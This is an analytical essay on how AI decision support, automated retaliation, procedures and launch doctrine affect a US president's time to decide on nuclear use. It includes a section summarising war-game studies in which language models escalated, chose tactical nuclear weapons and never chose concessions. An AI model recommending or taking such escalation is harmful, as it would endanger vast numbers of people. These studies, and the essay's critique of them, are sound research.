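Lowther and McGiffin conclude that the United States may need an AI system that detects an attack, chooses a response and directs the forces. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described this as giving AI control of the launch button, and noted its resemblance to Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death. Lowther and McGiffin say their system would go further than Perimeter because the AI would also assess the attack.

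Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* added detail. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the response chosen for the closest scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about it. Several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same assessment each time, and people would step in if they didn't.

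Manual mode is decision support, and much of its benefit would come from the peacetime rehearsal, which needs no AI. Automatic mode moves the decision earlier rather than widening the decision window. The president would have to decide before he could know why an attack had come or whether the warning was real. He would have less reason to strike early, since retaliation would be assured, but he would give up his chance to recognise a false alarm.

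A reply in War on the Rocks called Lowther and McGiffin's proposal "a recipe for disaster" and accused them of misreading the threats and expecting too much of automation. Even Cox and Williams, two relative optimists about AI quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, insist on a human in the loop for targeting and use. Agreement between algorithms is also a weak safeguard if they all rely on the same faulty data.

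Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI is "no panacea". They consider building forces that could better survive a first strike, but object that this would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans before responding. Automatic retaliation would not stop missiles already in flight, so it could prevent those deaths only by deterring the attack, which submarines at sea also do.

### Do automated threats frighten people more?

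Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated nuclear threat is more persuasive than an ordinary one. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft. Every participant read a vague warning and then an explicit nuclear threat, in which either people kept control of the launch or an AI system would launch automatically.

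The experiment used two samples of the British public, in September 2023 and February 2024, and a sample of members of Parliament in October 2024. The second and third studies left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision.

| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Effect of automation on willingness to defy the threat |
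|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Support for defying it about nine points lower |

The public in the first study also thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely with automation, while the members of Parliament saw no significant difference. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the research as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. For members of Parliament, the 2025 results support only the claim about backing down.

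The study is about automated launch, not decision support, and answering a questionnaire is very different from facing an ultimatum. But it suggests that a government could gain by appearing more automated than it is. That incentive makes it harder for any government to convince a rival that people are still in charge.

In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on, but a real rival might have to guess whether one was in use. If American crews cut their assessment from three minutes to one, an outside observer would struggle to tell whether they had checked the computer's answer or just passed it on. A rival that suspected they were not checking might fear that a false alarm would trigger a launch, and might ready its own forces.

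### When both sides save two minutes

Suppose two rivals both follow Blair's timetable, which leaves each leader seven minutes to decide. Each country then saves two minutes with AI.

Planners on both sides realise that the other side could now launch its missiles two minutes sooner. To keep the same chance of destroying those missiles on the ground, each side needs warheads that arrive two minutes sooner, so it moves its missile submarines closer to the other's coast.

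| Stage | Time until warheads land | Process time | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 27 minutes | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Each side saves two minutes | 27 minutes | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Each side plans for the other's faster launch | 25 minutes | 18 minutes | 7 minutes |
| The AI then fails in a crisis | 25 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |

The gain has disappeared by the third row. If the AI then breaks down, or staff stop trusting it, each leader has two minutes less to decide than before either country bought the software.

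Weapons do not adapt this easily in real life. Better American software doesn't make a Russian silo missile fly faster, and building new missiles takes years. But Lowther and McGiffin treat such a response as a serious option. One of their alternatives is to station missiles near an adversary's borders or coasts so that it has less time to react. The hope is that shared danger will push both sides into arms control. They believe this produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They also warn that if one nuclear power refuses to take part, a race for first-strike dominance will follow.

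Leaders can change their plans much faster than their weapons. Before anyone has launched, a leader may set his own deadline by how soon he thinks the rival could act. If he believes AI lets the rival act two minutes sooner, he may want to decide two minutes sooner himself. He would then lose the extra time AI had given him, even if both sides' forces stayed where they were.

### More time or more moves?

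In a regional war, a government can use the time it saves to act more often. In the earlier example, AI cuts planning from two hours to ten minutes, and leaders still discuss the options for an hour. Each side could then make ten moves in 12 hours instead of four.

Leaders would have as long as before to discuss each of their own moves, but they would have many more of the rival's moves to interpret. Diplomacy might not keep up. If a message took three hours to deliver and answer, the reply would previously have arrived in time for the next move. With a move every 70 minutes, two more moves would happen before it arrived.

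Either government could keep to four moves and use the other hours to think. But if only one did so, its rival could act more than twice as often. Military leaders who want AI to give them an edge over an adversary would probably resist slowing down alone.

Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The crash is a weak comparison for a nuclear launch because no person had to approve each trade. It is closer to a conventional war fought with drones and automated defences. Horowitz and colleagues worry that having to fight at machine speed in such a war could cause escalation neither side intended. Leaders would then face a nuclear crisis sooner, no matter how quickly their staff could brief them.

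### The same AI can hunt missiles

Missiles on trucks survive because they move and are hard to find. Horowitz and colleagues expect machine learning to help search large amounts of data for these missiles, but caution that a disarming strike needs real-time information.

That is difficult because the truck carrying the missile keeps moving while analysts confirm its location and the attacking missile flies. If the truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour, confirmation takes ten minutes and the flight takes 30, then by the time the warhead arrives the truck could be anywhere within 27 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of about 2,200 square kilometres. If AI cuts confirmation to two minutes, the area shrinks to about 1,400 square kilometres, still far too large for one warhead to cover. If the attacking missile also comes from nearby and takes only ten minutes, the area falls to about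 200 square kilometres. AI therefore threatens mobile missiles much more when combined with short flight times or continuous tracking.

The country that owns the missile trucks can't be sure how good its rival's software is, so it might send the trucks out of their bases earlier in a crisis or prepare to launch their missiles sooner. Either step could look like preparation for an attack, and preparing to launch sooner would also give the country's own leader less time to decide.

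The earlier warning that Admiral Correll wants from AI can cause the same problem. Lowther and McGiffin describe a policy, which they call controversial, of the United States striking first once intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. A rival who feared this would have good reason to hide or rush even defensive preparations.

### When does the gain survive?

The extra decision time is most likely to last if the rival has no strong reason to respond. A rival whose own forces can survive an attack loses little when American staff assess warnings faster, and doesn't need to move its submarines closer. It would also have less to fear from software that only tracks missiles in flight than from software that finds targets, though it might be unable to verify which kind the United States was using.

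AI that speeds up decisions can make a crisis more stable only if the country using it gives the saved minutes to its leader instead of launching sooner. The country also has to be able to manage without the AI, so that a breakdown doesn't leave the leader worse off than before.

A large attack from distant silos comes closest to meeting these conditions, because neither side can quickly change the flight time. A regional war meets them least well, because both sides can use the hours they save to make extra moves. Unfortunately, AI could save much more time in a regional war than in a large missile attack.

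### Language models in simulated crises

AI advice might also affect stability by encouraging leaders to escalate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues tested language models in invented crises. Most of the models escalated, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China war game, though the game had no nuclear options.

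In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Both then acted at the same time, and their actions could differ from what they had announced. In nearly all the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

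Nine of the games had no stated deadline and 12 did. GPT-5.2's behavior differed the most between the two groups. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its side ended up in a full-scale nuclear war twice, but only because the simulation randomly escalated its choice to represent an accident.

This result gives some support to the idea that fear of running out of time encourages escalation. But Payne's deadline was the turn on which the game ended, not a limit on how long a model could think, so a model that was behind faced permanent defeat. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

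The scoring encouraged escalation too. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a big enough lead won the game. A real leader who used nuclear weapons to take territory could lose far more than they gained.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different design. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend an action from a fixed list. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Models recommended nuclear threats more often, and the combined share for threats and use ranged from 8% to 23% across models.

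Part of the difference comes from counting whole games instead of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices on each turn. Even a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to it in almost half of such games. The rest probably comes from the scoring, how each side reacted to the other, and the different models.

The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Staff who asked an AI planning tool only once could therefore get a recommendation to make a threat without knowing that the next run might have advised against it. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear options chosen by three of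 the eight models by four to eight percentage points.

Neither study had a human leader, a real warning system or a time limit. Jensen and colleagues also left out the option of asking for more information, and having time to ask is one of the main reasons to want a longer decision window. The simulations can't show whether a president with nine minutes would be more careful than one with seven, whether a president would follow a model's advice, or how two governments would adapt to each other's faster systems over several years.

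### Promises to keep humans in control

All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in 2024. Congress then endorsed it in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, and the Trump administration endorsed it in May 2026.

These pledges seem to rule out Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. But Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a human does make the decision in their system, months in advance. To exclude that reading, a pledge would have to require the decision to come after the warning.

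None of the pledges appears to set a minimum time for deciding, so a president who approved an AI's recommendation after ten seconds would still keep them. The pledges also allow AI to shape the attack assessment and the list of options before the president hears them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

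A guarantee of minimum decision time would be hard to write. If the United States promised that its president would always take at least 15 minutes to decide, then by Blair's timetable the president could no longer launch the silo missiles before the incoming warheads landed. Rivals would also have no obvious way to check how long the president had taken.

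## How much time can procedures, training and non-AI equipment win?

A government can give its leader more time to decide by changing how its staff work, which is easier than promising its rivals that he will always take his time. In a large missile attack, quicker phone calls could give an American president two or three more minutes, about as much as AI might. Training might help him spend less of the available time finding out how the system works, though it would not give him more. If he trusted his command links to survive an attack, he would have less reason to decide before the warheads land, and this could help more than quicker calls or training.

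### The study Congress ordered

Chambers and colleagues wrote the most detailed public study of these measures. Members of the House of Representatives first wanted a study of reducing the role of launch under attack. After a compromise with the Senate, the law instead called for a study of the benefits and risks of options for giving the president more time to decide. The Pentagon assigned the study to the Institute for Defense Analyses in December 2018, and the institute's researchers reported in June 2019.

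They drew up a list of possible remedies from official documents and their 33 interviews, refined it at a workshop and tested it in two table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. They judged each remedy by how much time pressure it would relieve, whether it would help or harm other policy goals, and how costly and feasible it would be.

The published study contains no timings from the exercises, so its conclusions rest on expert judgement. A classified annex may contain more, but outsiders can't check it. The researchers also wanted later studies to hear more from intelligence agencies, regional commands and former senior political leaders. The limited input from former leaders is a weakness in a study of how a political leader decides.

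| Measure | Step it acts on | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for signs that a rival is preparing to launch | Before detection | Preparation starts sooner |
| Better radars and satellites | Detection and assessment | Slightly more time |
| Planned assessment after a nuclear strike | Assessment | More time in a regional war |
| A visual display for the president | Briefing | Better use of the same time |
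| A crisis handbook | Planning and deliberation | Better use of the same time |
| Clearer conference procedures | Conference and briefing | Better use of the same time |
| Training for senior advisers | Deliberation | Better use of the same time |
| Reliable conference links | Conference | Less risk of losing time |
| Forces that are harder to destroy | Deliberation | Less pressure to decide quickly |
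| Non-nuclear weapons for urgent strikes | Options | Less pressure to use nuclear weapons |
| Command links that survive an attack | Sending the order | Less pressure to decide quickly |

Chambers and colleagues estimate the time gained only for better sensors, and they say only that it would be seconds or minutes. They also considered and rejected giving up the option of a quick launch.

### Getting people on the line sooner

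In Blair's timetable, staff need five minutes to notify the president and connect his advisers. Halving that time would end the briefing at minute 7.5 instead of minute 10 and give the president 9.5 minutes to decide instead of seven. Using AI to cut the warning crews' assessment to one minute would give him nine minutes.

Staff could save some of this time by dialling everyone at once and briefing the president as soon as he answers. A standing rule could also let the Pentagon's command centre call him without first asking the defense secretary. Neither change needs new technology, but the president might hear his options before the people he most wants to consult have joined the call.

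Staff could also save time, without working any faster, by starting their calls earlier. In Blair's account, they begin calling at minute four, after the crews have reported how confident they are in the warning. If they called the advisers at minute one, when the satellites detect the missiles, and added the president by minute six, the briefing would end at minute seven and leave him ten minutes to decide.

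The drawback is that many of the calls would be unnecessary. At the 1977–83 peak of 255 missile display conferences a year, the defense secretary would get about five calls a week, and he might soon stop hurrying to answer them. Staff could limit the early calls to warnings of many missiles. Chambers and colleagues expect advisers to hold their own conference before the president joins, so the military may already be saving some of this time.

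Quicker calls, like faster assessment by AI, save time only before radar confirmation, and they could let more false alarms reach the president. Based on Barrett and colleagues' figures, 21% of alarms would still be unresolved if the president joined the call at minute 6.5, compared with about 10% at minute 9.

Ordinary software could save two minutes by formatting the launch order. Combined with halving the length of the conference, that would give the president 11.5 minutes.

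If a submarine's missile takes 15 minutes to reach Washington, halving the length of the conference would raise the president's decision time from about two minutes to 4.5. If the missile takes ten minutes, the briefing would still end half a minute too late for him to get an order out.

Chambers and colleagues propose a clearer conference rather than a shorter one. They want officers to put the threat in context and explain the risks of each option in words a politician would use. When the president is too busy for an exercise, they suggest that a former elected official or one of the president's confidants take his place, so that staff can practise with someone who thinks as he does.

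A smoother procedure could also hurry the president. Chambers and colleagues reply that it should support his choice without pressing him to make one. This rule is sensible, but the complaints Blair reported in 2020 suggest that exercises did not yet follow it.

### Making better use of the same minutes

Suppose the president spends two of his seven minutes asking what the options mean. If he already knew, he could spend all seven choosing between them, though the missiles would still land at the same time. Nobody has measured how much time presidents lose this way.

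The president's advisers may not be much help, since Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise him have had very little exposure to nuclear decisions. The nuclear weapons briefings that new administrations receive cover equipment and procedures, not how to decide in a crisis. The researchers recommend an annual war game or table-top exercise for senior advisers.

The researchers foresee several objections. Cabinet members are busy, and one who attends a single exercise may rely on it too heavily in a real crisis. News of a poor performance could also leak, which would embarrass the official and perhaps weaken deterrence. The researchers answer that cabinet members will make time if the president does, and that organisers can find a discreet way to involve them. The first answer is fairly weak, because the researchers also report that senior advisers have generally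 neglected this role since the Cold War ended.

Another proposal is a crisis handbook with a section on each nuclear-armed adversary. Each section would describe the adversary's weapons, how its leaders might use them, and the decisions the president might face as a conflict grew. Officials would write the handbook when a new administration reviews nuclear policy, so it could also record which responses the new president would never consider.

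Chambers and colleagues accept that no handbook can predict the details of a crisis. They argue that officials could adapt an agreed process faster than they could invent one, and that a handbook would require only staff time. It would help mostly in a regional war. Seven minutes is too short to read a handbook, though officers could still leave out options the president had already ruled out.

Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn also want legal questions settled before a crisis. In *The President and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), they propose that government lawyers review every prepared nuclear option. The defense secretary would then approve each option after consulting the secretary of state, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence.

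Moniz and Nunn would also have the president consult congressional leaders during a crisis when possible. In a large attack, calling more people could lengthen the slowest step before the president can deliberate, so they would make consultation depend on the time available and the size of the reported attack.

In 2019 the president would probably have received the briefing by voice or video call, without the kind of visual aids that forecasters use to explain a hurricane. The Air Force was already developing a display to go with the call. It would have to work wherever the president was, stay up to date, and show enough detail to be accurate without becoming hard to read. If the data were wrong, a clear display could mislead him faster than a confusing one.

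Reliable conference links mainly protect the time the president already has. He or his advisers could be travelling when a warning comes, and a dropped call might waste a minute or more. Chambers and colleagues suggest using commercial technology where possible and providing several routes for each call. Some equipment would still have to work after nuclear explosions, which is expensive.

### Signs before a launch and facts after a strike

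During the Cold War, American analysts followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces closely enough to notice when something changed. Chambers and colleagues report that this practice has since weakened. They recommend reviving it and sharing the results with the president's advisers, so the advisers can prepare before any missile is launched.

This would take analysts away from other work, and they might read too much into an ordinary exercise. The researchers think the harm from such mistakes would be limited, because the signs would prompt planning, not a launch. But they overlook that a mistaken forecast, whether from an analyst or AI, could make a later false alarm more convincing to warning crews.

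New sensors would help most against an attack on Washington by cruise missiles or hypersonic gliders, which existing sensors can miss. JLENS, a programme that gave some warning of these weapons, had ended by 2019. For other attacks, Chambers and colleagues think the gain is too small to justify new sensors on its own, so they would base spending on missile defence and intelligence needs.

They expect more from planning how to assess the damage after an adversary has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war. The president would want to know what the weapon hit, how many people it killed, what the attacker hoped to achieve and how allies were reacting. Warning sensors provide very little of this information. If officials agreed beforehand what the president would need to know and how soon, each agency could start collecting its part at once. Officials would still have to guess at the attacker's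 intentions, and setting a deadline would not make that guess more reliable.

### Less reason to hurry

A president who thinks he is about to lose contact with his forces has a reason to order a strike while he still can. If he trusts the communications network to survive, he can wait for better information. Waiting just until the first warheads were due would add at least ten minutes to the seven in Blair's timetable. Chambers and colleagues therefore want several command centres, on the ground, in the air and at sea, that could keep working for a long time under attack.

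*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) centers on the same idea. Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, saw a stalemate between people who mainly fear a deliberate attack and people who mainly fear an accidental war. Proposals to slow down launches would require the first group to accept more of the danger they fear most. Ford hoped both groups could support stronger command links, which would preserve the ability to launch quickly but weaken the reason for using it.

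The argument is good, but it depends on a network that can survive attacks nobody can fully test it against. Chambers and colleagues also warn of competing demands for money. The network needs to survive a massive nuclear attack and to coordinate nuclear and conventional forces in a regional war, which they consider more likely. The government may not be able to afford both at once.

Missiles that are harder to destroy would reduce the pressure in a similar way. The Obama administration considered a mobile land-based missile, partly to give the president more time, but decided against it. Chambers and colleagues call a mobile missile the most straightforward way to make the force much more survivable, but they expect it to be expensive and unpopular with the public, so they recommend only keeping the option open. A cheaper alternative is to practise sending more submarines to sea and putting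 bombers on alert in a crisis, although a rival could mistake that for preparation to attack.

In a regional war, a fast conventional missile might destroy a nuclear missile truck before it fires, so the president would not have to choose between a nuclear strike and doing nothing. The United States had few such weapons ready in 2019. Rivals might respond by building more nuclear missiles so that some would survive.

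Ford also favours missile defence. Karas explains that a small system could stop a few missiles launched by accident, and would leave both the United States and Russia able to retaliate after a large attack. But Russia could see it as the start of a bigger system and keep more of its own missiles on alert. The Russian president might then feel more rushed, even if the American president felt less so.

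### Asking the other side

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. According to Karas, Boris Yeltsin apparently did not use the hotline during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, which was the kind of event the 1971 agreement covers.

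Nobody seems to have estimated how many minutes a hotline could save. A president with seven minutes to decide might not get an answer in time, and he might not believe a denial, since a government that had launched a surprise attack would also deny it. A message sent before anyone is alarmed is more useful. Ford describes how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials used a link separate from the hotline to assure Russia that the sudden US security alert was not aimed at it. The same link carries advance notices of missile launches. If a notice has reached the crew on duty, they can dismiss the warning from that launch sooner.

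The two countries also tried to share what their sensors detected. One project, RAMOS, was meant to launch two satellites to send data to both governments. It had collapsed by 2004, and Ford blames rising costs, friction between the organisations and a lack of interest among leaders. In 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a joint centre for warning data, but arguments over liability for American contractors in Russia delayed it for years. Ford was optimistic in 2010, when the liability problem appeared to be resolved. In 2019 Moniz and Nunn described how military and political dialogue had shrunk since the Ukraine crisis of 2014.

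Shared data could help staff settle a false alarm sooner, which a faster briefing can't do. A second country's sensors might show that a missile was heading elsewhere or did not exist. However, Karas reports that Geoffrey Forden of the Congressional Budget Office warned that Russia might suspect the Americans of tampering with their data, because they would process it before sharing it. Shared data is therefore easier to trust when a third country has launched the rocket and neither side has a motive to lie. Karas adds that a joint centre could not replace a good Russian warning system. One option the Budget Office listed was to let American companies sell Russia parts for its own system.

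Andreasen, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, proposes renewed crisis talks between NATO and Russia and an agreement among countries not to mount cyberattacks on each other's warning and command systems. Leaders who trusted this promise would be less afraid of losing their sensors early in a crisis and less likely to mistake a blank screen for the start of an attack. But it is hard to tell who is behind a cyberattack, as Andreasen notes, so it would be hard to tell who had broken the promise.

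### Destroying a missile after launch

Test missiles carry explosives that officials can set off by radio if a missile strays off course. The military could fit similar devices to nuclear missiles, so that a president who had launched them on a false warning could destroy them in flight. Andreasen wants the US government to study this idea, and Moniz and Nunn want the government to report to Congress on whether it is feasible.

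Karas thinks the devices would win "only a few minutes of decision time", but in Blair's timetable those minutes come at a very useful moment. The American silo missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads are due between minutes 27 and 30. If nothing has exploded by minute 30, the president has strong evidence that the alarm was false, and the American missiles have been flying for only three to eight minutes.

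The device would have to keep working after the engines stop. According to Ford, the Soviet Union fitted its submarine missiles with self-destruct devices that worked while the engines were burning. The engines of an American silo missile burn for only about three minutes, so by minute 30 such a device would be too late for nearly all the missiles.

Russia would also have detected the launch. If its leaders had the same timetable as the Americans, they would have to decide by minute 39. That would leave the United States nine minutes to destroy its missiles and convince Russia that the launch was a mistake. Karas warns that confirmation could easily come too late.

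Military officers have also traditionally objected that an enemy could steal or break the codes and destroy the missiles in a real war. Stronger codes would reduce that danger but could not rule it out. Ford points out that a president's indecision does no harm before a launch but lets the warheads land after one. A president who thought he could take the order back might also give it more readily.

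### What has the United States adopted?

By 2019, the United States had already revised the conference scripts and trained the officers who run the calls. It had also reduced each silo missile to a single warhead, so that an enemy would gain less by destroying it. Its missiles are aimed at the open ocean by default, which limits the harm from an accidental launch but gives the president no extra time, since crews can quickly enter new targets.

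In 2018 the Pentagon made the head of STRATCOM responsible for the whole NC3 network. Chambers and colleagues explain that nobody had clearly been in charge before, which had slowed improvements for decades. STRATCOM's new centre for the network had begun work by April 2019, though Chambers and colleagues expected it to take time to make a difference.

It is harder to tell how much the government has done since then. The new infrared satellites are late, and the land-based missiles are still in silos. Public statements about modernising the network don't show whether a president's advisers now attend regular exercises or whether anyone has written the crisis handbook.

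The clearest later step is a fail-safe review, in which independent experts look for weaknesses that could lead to an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. According to NTI, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, to lead one in the early 1990s. Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, and the Biden administration announced in October 2022 that it would commission one. NTI's *Failsafe Review* (2022) explains that the new review was to cover the weapons, NC3 and the warning systems.

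The announcement is evidence of a commitment, but not of any change to the system. Andreasen wanted such reviews to include ways of giving leaders more time, but they are usually meant to strengthen safeguards, and an extra check can lengthen the process. Reviewers would therefore need to measure how much time each new safeguard takes and estimate how many errors it prevents.

Chambers and colleagues give no budget figures for their measures. They judge that better procedures and better-prepared advisers would bring the most benefit for the least money, and that improved missile-warning sensors would often be expensive for the little time they add.

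## How much time would a change of launch doctrine win?

If a president did not have to launch the silo missiles before the enemy's warheads arrived, he could take hours or days to decide, instead of the seven minutes in Blair's timetable. AI might add two minutes to those seven. But the longer wait helps only if the president or a successor survives the attack and can still reach the forces.

### Why doctrine sets the deadline

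The silo missiles set a deadline only for a president who wants to launch them before impact. If he is willing to lose them, he can wait as long as the surviving forces can still receive and carry out an order.

The president's deadline for ordering a submarine launch could be months away. In Blair's timetable, the president decides at minute 17 and the first submarine missiles leave 18 minutes later, at minute 35. Each boat then fires one missile every 15 seconds. If the command links still worked, the president could instead give the order at minute 60 or a week later, and the first missiles would still leave 18 minutes after it. Blair thinks submarines could stay at sea, ready to launch, for months after a nuclear war began.

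Bombers would start firing cruise missiles or dropping bombs eight to 12 hours after the Russian launch, and the president could call them back before then.

Waiting past minute 30 would also expose nearly every false alarm, because no warheads would explode. If the attack were real, the president would know what it had hit.

### What would be left after an attack?

If the president waits, he could lose every missile in a silo. The next table gives an estimate of what he would still have. The deployed totals come from UNDEF's summary. They are close to an official treaty count from September 2022, published by the Congressional Research Service, of 396 silo missiles and 981 submarine warheads.

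| Force | Deployed warheads | Left after a surprise attack | Left if a crisis gave time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 970 | 320–400 | 810 |
| Silo missiles | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Bombers | 300 | 0 | 0–300 |
| Tactical bombs in Europe | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,770 | 320–400 | 810–1,110 |

The surprise-attack column counts only submarines on "hard alert" in their patrol areas. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, using data from about 2021, puts four or five of the 12 operational boats on hard alert. The crisis column assumes, for illustration, that ten boats reach the sea. Both columns spread the warheads evenly among the boats.

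In a surprise attack, launching all 400 silo missiles in time would at least double the number of warheads the president could send. If the attack came during a crisis, with more submarines at sea, launching them would add between a third and a half.

These estimates are probably pessimistic. Submarines travelling to or from their patrol areas might also survive. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo missiles survived a first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would already be empty. These results depend on how accurate and reliable Russian warheads are, and nobody can test an attack of that size.

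The silo missiles would add little speed. In Blair's timetable, warheads from silos and submarines all reach Russia between minutes 50 and 60.

Chambers and colleagues, who want to keep the option of launching early, accept that Russia almost certainly could not destroy a large portion of US nuclear forces. Russia would have to get far better at finding submarines first. Until then, they write, a first strike would leave it open to "significant retaliation".

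### Who would give the order?

The surviving submarines need an order to fire, and Blair considers this the main weakness of riding out an attack, even though he wants to end launch on warning. He writes that during the Cold War, a few dozen warheads aimed at command posts and communications could have put retaliation in serious doubt.

Blair once worked as a support officer for the command plane that the military kept in the air around the clock with a general on board. He recalls that its three-mile antenna tended to jam as the crew unwound it. Analysts also predicted that electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. Engineers have since given command aircraft some protection against those pulses, but Blair still doubts that the network would survive.

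Every president from Eisenhower to Reagan also allowed senior commanders to launch without him if the country's leaders were dead or out of contact and a known enemy had carried out nuclear strikes. This eased the pressure to launch on warning, but a general could have ordered a strike that the president did not want. Blair reports that Bill Clinton withdrew the arrangement in about 1993. Blair expects the question of whether to delegate this authority to return during the emergency conference if a president chooses to ride out an attack, so the president might have to settle it in the same few minutes.

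Changing the rule for silo missiles would also do nothing for a president who expected a submarine's missile to kill him within ten minutes.

### Doubts inside the government

Officials argued about launching on warning long before it entered the war plans. A witness recalled Robert McNamara telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if the country needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure enough survived.

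The National Security Archive has published many later objections. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a hawkish official then negotiating arms limits with the Soviet Union, said the practice would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, called it "accident prone" in 1975. In 1978 Pentagon analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

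The Pentagon added launch under attack to the war plan in October 1979. William Odom, the White House military assistant, objected that the warning system was not good enough to show whether the silos were under attack, and that many of the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The option originally covered only silo-based missiles, but planners extended it to submarines and bombers during the 1980s.

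Supporters of keeping the option to launch on warning mainly valued the doubt it created in Moscow. Harold Brown, later Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that it would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". In a 1975 meeting, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft saw no disadvantage in appearing irrational to the Soviet Union on this point. Ronald Reagan's nuclear directive said the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do.

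The threat to launch under attack may have been partly a bluff. In 1981 defense officials studied a case in which Soviet submarine missiles would hit the command network 3.5 minutes after the first one left the water. They judged the chance "extremely low" that the network could reliably carry out a launch under attack.

Later presidents criticised the high state of alert and then mostly kept it. George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off day-to-day alert in 1991, but the silo missiles stayed ready. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush wanted to take as many weapons as possible off high alert. Two years later, his administration concluded that US forces were not on a "hair trigger". Barack Obama promised in 2007 to work with Russia on the problem, then kept the existing alert levels in his 2010 review. Brown and Lewis note that in his 2013 guidance he directed the Pentagon to look for further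 ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. US policy in 2026 still appears to be to keep the option without relying on it.

### Four ways to move the deadline

| Change | War plans | Hardware | Orders | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the option but make it less attractive | Assume that retaliation may take days | Stronger command links, perhaps missile defence | Immediate launch remains available | Seven minutes or several days, as the president chooses |
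| Decide under attack | Add a delayed strike by the surviving forces | Links that can carry a cancellation | Launch in a few hours unless the president cancels | Seven minutes to give the order, then a few hours to cancel it |
| End launch under attack and de-alert | Remove launches before impact | Physical barriers to a quick launch, stronger command links | No retaliation until after impact | Hours to weeks, if leaders and links survive |
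| Retire the silo missiles | Move their targets to other forces | Close the silos | No order for silo missiles | Hours to weeks, if leaders and links survive |

### Keep the option but make it less attractive

In *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (2010), Ford proposes keeping the missiles ready to launch but giving the president fewer reasons to launch them. Stronger command links would let the president wait, while an enemy still could not count on destroying the missiles in their silos. Ford thought riding out an attack might have seemed impossible when each side expected a massive Cold War strike, but could become realistic as arsenals shrank.

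That hope looks weaker in 2026. *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, an unofficial online compilation, reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, has expired without a replacement. If Russia deploys more warheads, the command network will have to survive a larger attack than Ford had in mind.

Brown and Lewis propose that the president change his instructions to the military, dropping the requirement for a prompt response and asking for several options that assume the forces will wait for days or longer. Commanders would deploy and exercise their forces on that assumption, and staff would have to be able to draw up new options during a crisis. Some weapons, including those on submarines, would stay on alert. The aim would be to give the president time to confirm that an attack had happened, how large it was and who launched it.

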